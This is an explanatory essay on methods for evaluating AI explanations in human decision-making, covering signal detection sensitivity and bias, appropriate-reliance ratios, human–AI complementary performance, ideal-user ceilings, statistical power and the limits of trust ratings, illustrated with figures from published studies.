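Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones from their general tendency to believe predictions. It assumes that each prediction gives the person a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. The strengths of these impressions form a bell curve for right predictions and another of the same width, centred lower, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The person believes a prediction when their impression is stronger than some threshold. Bias, written c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a negative value means the person leans towards belief.

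Researchers can work out both from two percentages. Let H be the share of right predictions that people believe and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

In HIVE, where people judged predictions from explanations alone, they believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. Subtracting the z-scores of these percentages gives a sensitivity of 0.619 − 0.090, or about 0.53, and bias is about −0.35. For GradCAM heatmaps the percentages were 72.4 and 67.2, which give a sensitivity of 0.595 − 0.445, or 0.15, and a bias of −0.52. People tended to believe predictions with both methods, but with the heatmaps they could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones. If half the predictions were right and people had no bias,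 they would judge about 60% correctly at a sensitivity of 0.53 and about 53% at 0.15.

These figures are rough because they come from group averages, and Kim and colleagues did not calculate them. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.9 points for ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and each study had only 50 people. If each person's two percentages varied independently, the margin of error on the difference between 0.53 and 0.15 would be about 0.4 either way, so the prototypes' advantage is not established.

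Averaging rates across people also tends to understate sensitivity. Suppose one person believes 98% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, while another, more sceptical, believes 50% and 2%. Each has a sensitivity of about 2.05, but their average rates, 74% and 26%, give only 1.29. It is better to estimate each person's sensitivity and then average the results, but that requires many more judgements per person than most studies collect.

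Calculating sensitivity and bias can change how we interpret a result. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge a language model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), some saw a summary of the trace, some saw an argument for the answer, and some saw arguments for and against it. The last three columns of the table include sensitivity and bias calculated from the published percentages.

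| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
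| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity). But sensitivity was at least as high among people who read the reasoning trace. They accepted more wrong answers because they accepted more answers overall, both right and wrong. A warning that half the answers are wrong might correct this tendency, but it can't make people better at telling which ones are wrong. The study had 25 people per condition, with eight problems each, so all of these differences are uncertain.

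### Appropriate reliance

Neither of the measures so far can separate reliance on the model from mere agreement with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, and then answer again. They calculate two ratios:

- relative AI reliance, which is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer;
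- relative self-reliance, which is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer.

The table shows 100 invented decisions, assuming that people never change an answer that the model confirms.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
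| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. Without people's first answers, researchers would see only that people agreed in the end with 69 of the model's 80 right labels (86%) and 11 of its 20 wrong ones (55%). Both figures overstate the model's influence, because people had already chosen the right answer in 58 of the 69 agreements and had already made the same mistake in eight of the 11.

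In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% when it gave only its advice (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

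A person who ignores all advice keeps every right answer, and so has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero. High self-reliance without explanations therefore doesn't by itself show that people could recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. Comparing how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice is more informative. With advice alone, people switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the difference. With highlighted words, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. The explanation may have helped a little, but neither ratio alone could have shown this.

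Another weakness is that the ratios use only the cases in which the person and the model disagree. In the invented table, this excludes 66 of the 100 decisions, and relative self-reliance is calculated from only 12. Excluding so many cases also makes estimates from real studies imprecise. Casolin and colleagues found that relative self-reliance was lower when people saw similar images than with label-only support, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.0 to 24.6 points.

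Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour researchers want to observe. Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their "forcing" designs to make people think before accepting advice. The ratios therefore describe people who have already committed to an answer, and people who see the advice immediately may follow it more readily. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used the two-step procedure.

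The review found little agreement on what to call each outcome. In eight of the decisions in the table, the person and the model were both wrong. These count as over-reliance under the older definition, but Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. Readers who compare "appropriate reliance" across papers have to check each paper's formula first.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) collected many of these formulas and added a correction for chance. If 70% of people's responses to advice are appropriate and chance would produce 50%, the corrected score is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found that agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely.

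### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. In the invented table, the person scored 70% alone, the model 80% and the two together 78%. The model's advice raised the person's score by eight percentage points, but using the model alone would have been better.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In a study where scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, those differences would be a gain of nearly ten points and a loss of about three and a half.

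Whether people and an AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone classified about 81% of bird images correctly, the AI about 73%, and the two together about 90%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, compared with about 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

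*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, human–AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

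The two analyses differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone in experiments with explanations (p = 0.002). Neither result isolates the effect of explanations, because the experiments with and without them also differ in their tasks, participants and models. Vaccaro and colleagues call the newer finding exploratory for this reason.

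Complementary performance is the right test for deciding whether to keep a person involved at all, but a poor test of an explanation. An explanation can improve people's decisions without making the person and model together more accurate than the model alone. The test also gets harder to pass as models improve. If a model is right 99% of the time, a person can add at most one percentage point, and failing to add it is weak evidence about how well the explanation works. Where the law requires a human decision, the improvement over people deciding alone may matter more.

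### The most that an ideal user could gain

A three-point gain is much better when only four points were available than when 20 were. In the invented table, a person who always knew whether to switch would score 92%, because either the first answer or the advice was right in 92 cases. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a more general way to find the highest possible score, taken from her paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun.

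Their method requires researchers to state the decision exactly: which actions are available, what is uncertain, what information people have, and how many points each action earns in each case. They can then calculate the score of an ideal user, who knows how often each combination of information and outcome occurs and always picks the best action. The framework defines three quantities:

- The theoretic value is the ideal user's score with all the information in each case, minus the score from always giving the single best answer.
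- The potential complementary value is the ideal user's score with that information and people's own answers, minus the score with people's answers alone.
- The behavioural value is the gain that real people show in a randomised experiment when they receive the explanation as well as the case and the model's prediction.

An ideal user gains nothing from a list of concepts, because the list is computed from the photograph and the model's output, and an ideal user has already extracted all the information in those. Real people miss things in photographs, and an explanation can point them out. An explanation can therefore help people gain at most the value of the information in the case, and the outcome of interest is how much of that value they gain because of it.

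The sparrow study can illustrate the arithmetic, although its researchers did not use this framework. The birds were split evenly between two species, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The six true concept values are enough to identify every bird, and Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six were visible. An ideal user would score 100%, so the theoretic value is 50 points. People without support scored 73%, so the potential complementary value is about 27 points. People with only the label scored 79%, which left 21 points to gain. Those who could also read the concepts scored 82%, so the concepts added three of those 21 points, or about 14%.

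When the ceiling on improvement is low, a null result is weak evidence against an explanation. If 95% of transactions are honest and all mistakes count equally, approving every transaction scores 95%, so no explanation can add more than five percentage points. An experiment on that task would probably find no effect, even with an excellent explanation. Hullman recommends calculating both ceilings before testing anyone.

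The ceilings are only as reliable as the data and scoring used to calculate them. With few examples and many features, researchers can overestimate what an ideal user could predict. The scoring may also leave out something that matters, such as whether a loan officer can justify a refusal to the applicant. A high ceiling shows that there is room for improvement, but not that a particular explanation can provide it.

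### Time and unaided skill

An explanation that improves decisions may still not be worth the time it takes. The HIVE studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average for ProtoPNet and 6.9 for GradCAM. Those times include instructions and questionnaires, so they only roughly indicate how long each explanation takes to use.

A more useful figure is the extra time per extra right decision. If an explanation adds 15 seconds to each case and produces two more right answers in every hundred, each extra right answer takes 1,500 seconds divided by two, or twelve and a half minutes. That would be acceptable in cancer diagnosis but too long for sorting holiday photographs. In the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, two of the explanations added about 15 seconds per transaction, or roughly two hours over 500 transactions, with no measurable benefit. Time is an imperfect measure, because people paid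 by the task hurry and may decide carelessly.

Unaided skill is how well people do after the help is gone. Studies usually measure it with an unaided test, a session with support and a second unaided test. If a group that saw explanations improved from 60% to 70%, and a label-only group improved from 60% to 66%, the explanations would account for four of the ten points and practice or the labels for the other six. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues that used this design with two game-like tasks. Concept-based explanations improved people's unaided play, but each condition had only 15 people. The Social Security experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* also measured unaided skill.

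Such designs measure how well explanations teach, which is a different aim from supporting a decision. A birdwatcher who always has the model at hand may not need to learn from it, whereas a radiologist who must notice its failures probably does. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) connects the two aims by studying how human learning affects appropriate reliance. But most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people keep a skill or gradually lose it by depending on the model. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even their 420 papers don't settle this question.

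### Why "no significant difference" is not "no benefit"

All these measures can miss a real effect if a study is too small. In the sparrow study, 79% accuracy with the label and 82% with readable concepts did not differ significantly. To see how little that proves, suppose the true figures are exactly 79% and 82%. The number of independent decisions needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.79 × 0.21 + 0.82 × 0.18)/0.03² ≈ 2,700

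The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning four out of five such studies would detect the difference. The sparrow study had about 85 people per condition making ten decisions each, or roughly 850 decisions, which gave it at best a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gain of three points. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about seven.

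The required n is higher than this because decisions by the same person aren't independent. The adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. If each person makes ten decisions and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and the study needs about 4,000 decisions from 400 people in each condition. Having everyone work under both conditions reduces the number needed.

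Error detection is even harder to measure. Distinguishing a detection rate of 55% from one of 60% takes about 1,500 decisions per condition on items the model mislabelled. If each person sees two such items, each condition needs more than 750 people, before any adjustment for ρ.

Researchers who want to show that an explanation makes no important difference can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, say three percentage points, and test whether the true difference is significantly below +3 and significantly above −3. If both tests succeed, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. The sparrow result fails because its estimated difference is three points. The test also requires a large study. If true accuracy were 80% in both conditions, researchers would need about 3,000 independent decisions in each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

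Small studies also produce false successes, particularly when researchers have many results to choose from. If an explanation has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Preregistration guards against this by requiring researchers to publish the main measure, the comparison, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the smallest difference that would matter before they collect data. Readers can then tell a planned result from one the researchers found after trying several analyses. A preregistered study can still be too small to give a reliable result.

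### What ratings are good for

Ratings measure people's feelings directly, and they are also related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, but they could not show whether people were right to follow it.

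Ratings may change in the direction that researchers want without a change in behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers at NASA edit two texts that a language model had written about scientific papers. For one text, the editors had an interface that broke the model's answers into claims and marked which ones the papers supported. For the other, they had ordinary links to sources. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the detailed interface and 4.22 with the links (p = 0.015).

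Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the original wording editors kept, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes. Editors did not rewrite more with the detailed interface, where the average was 0.75, than with the links, where it was 0.73 (p = 0.313). The researchers think that people became more cautious but lacked the time and energy to act on it. Trust measurements alone would have suggested that the interface made people more careful.

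The preregistered experiment had 26 participants, and the amount of editing varied widely, so it could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Its measure also doesn't distinguish correct edits from incorrect ones, so replacing a false claim counts the same as replacing a true one of equal length. Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people switched to correct advice more often when words were highlighted, yet trust averaged 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

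Ratings are most useful alongside scored decisions, which they can help explain. When performance doesn't improve, a clearer display may be worth testing if people call the current one confusing. If they call it perfectly clear, the problem is probably something else, perhaps that the explanation can't reveal the errors. Designers can also use ratings of workload or willingness to use a system to predict whether people will abandon a version that works. Schuff and colleagues recommend scales that researchers have already tested, because there is no way to check that a single improvised question measures the intended feeling.

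### How to judge a published study

1. Did people make the decision that the explanation is meant to help with, and did the researchers score it against known right answers?
2. Was there a label-only group, working on the same items with the same instructions?
3. Are the results split by whether the model was right, and how many of its errors did each person see?
4. If people caught more errors, did they also reject more right labels?
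5. If the paper reports "appropriate reliance", what is the formula, and did people answer before they saw the advice?
6. How much could an ideal user have gained on this task?
7. If the researchers found no difference, how large a benefit does the confidence interval still allow?
8. Did they choose the main measure and the exclusions before they saw the data?
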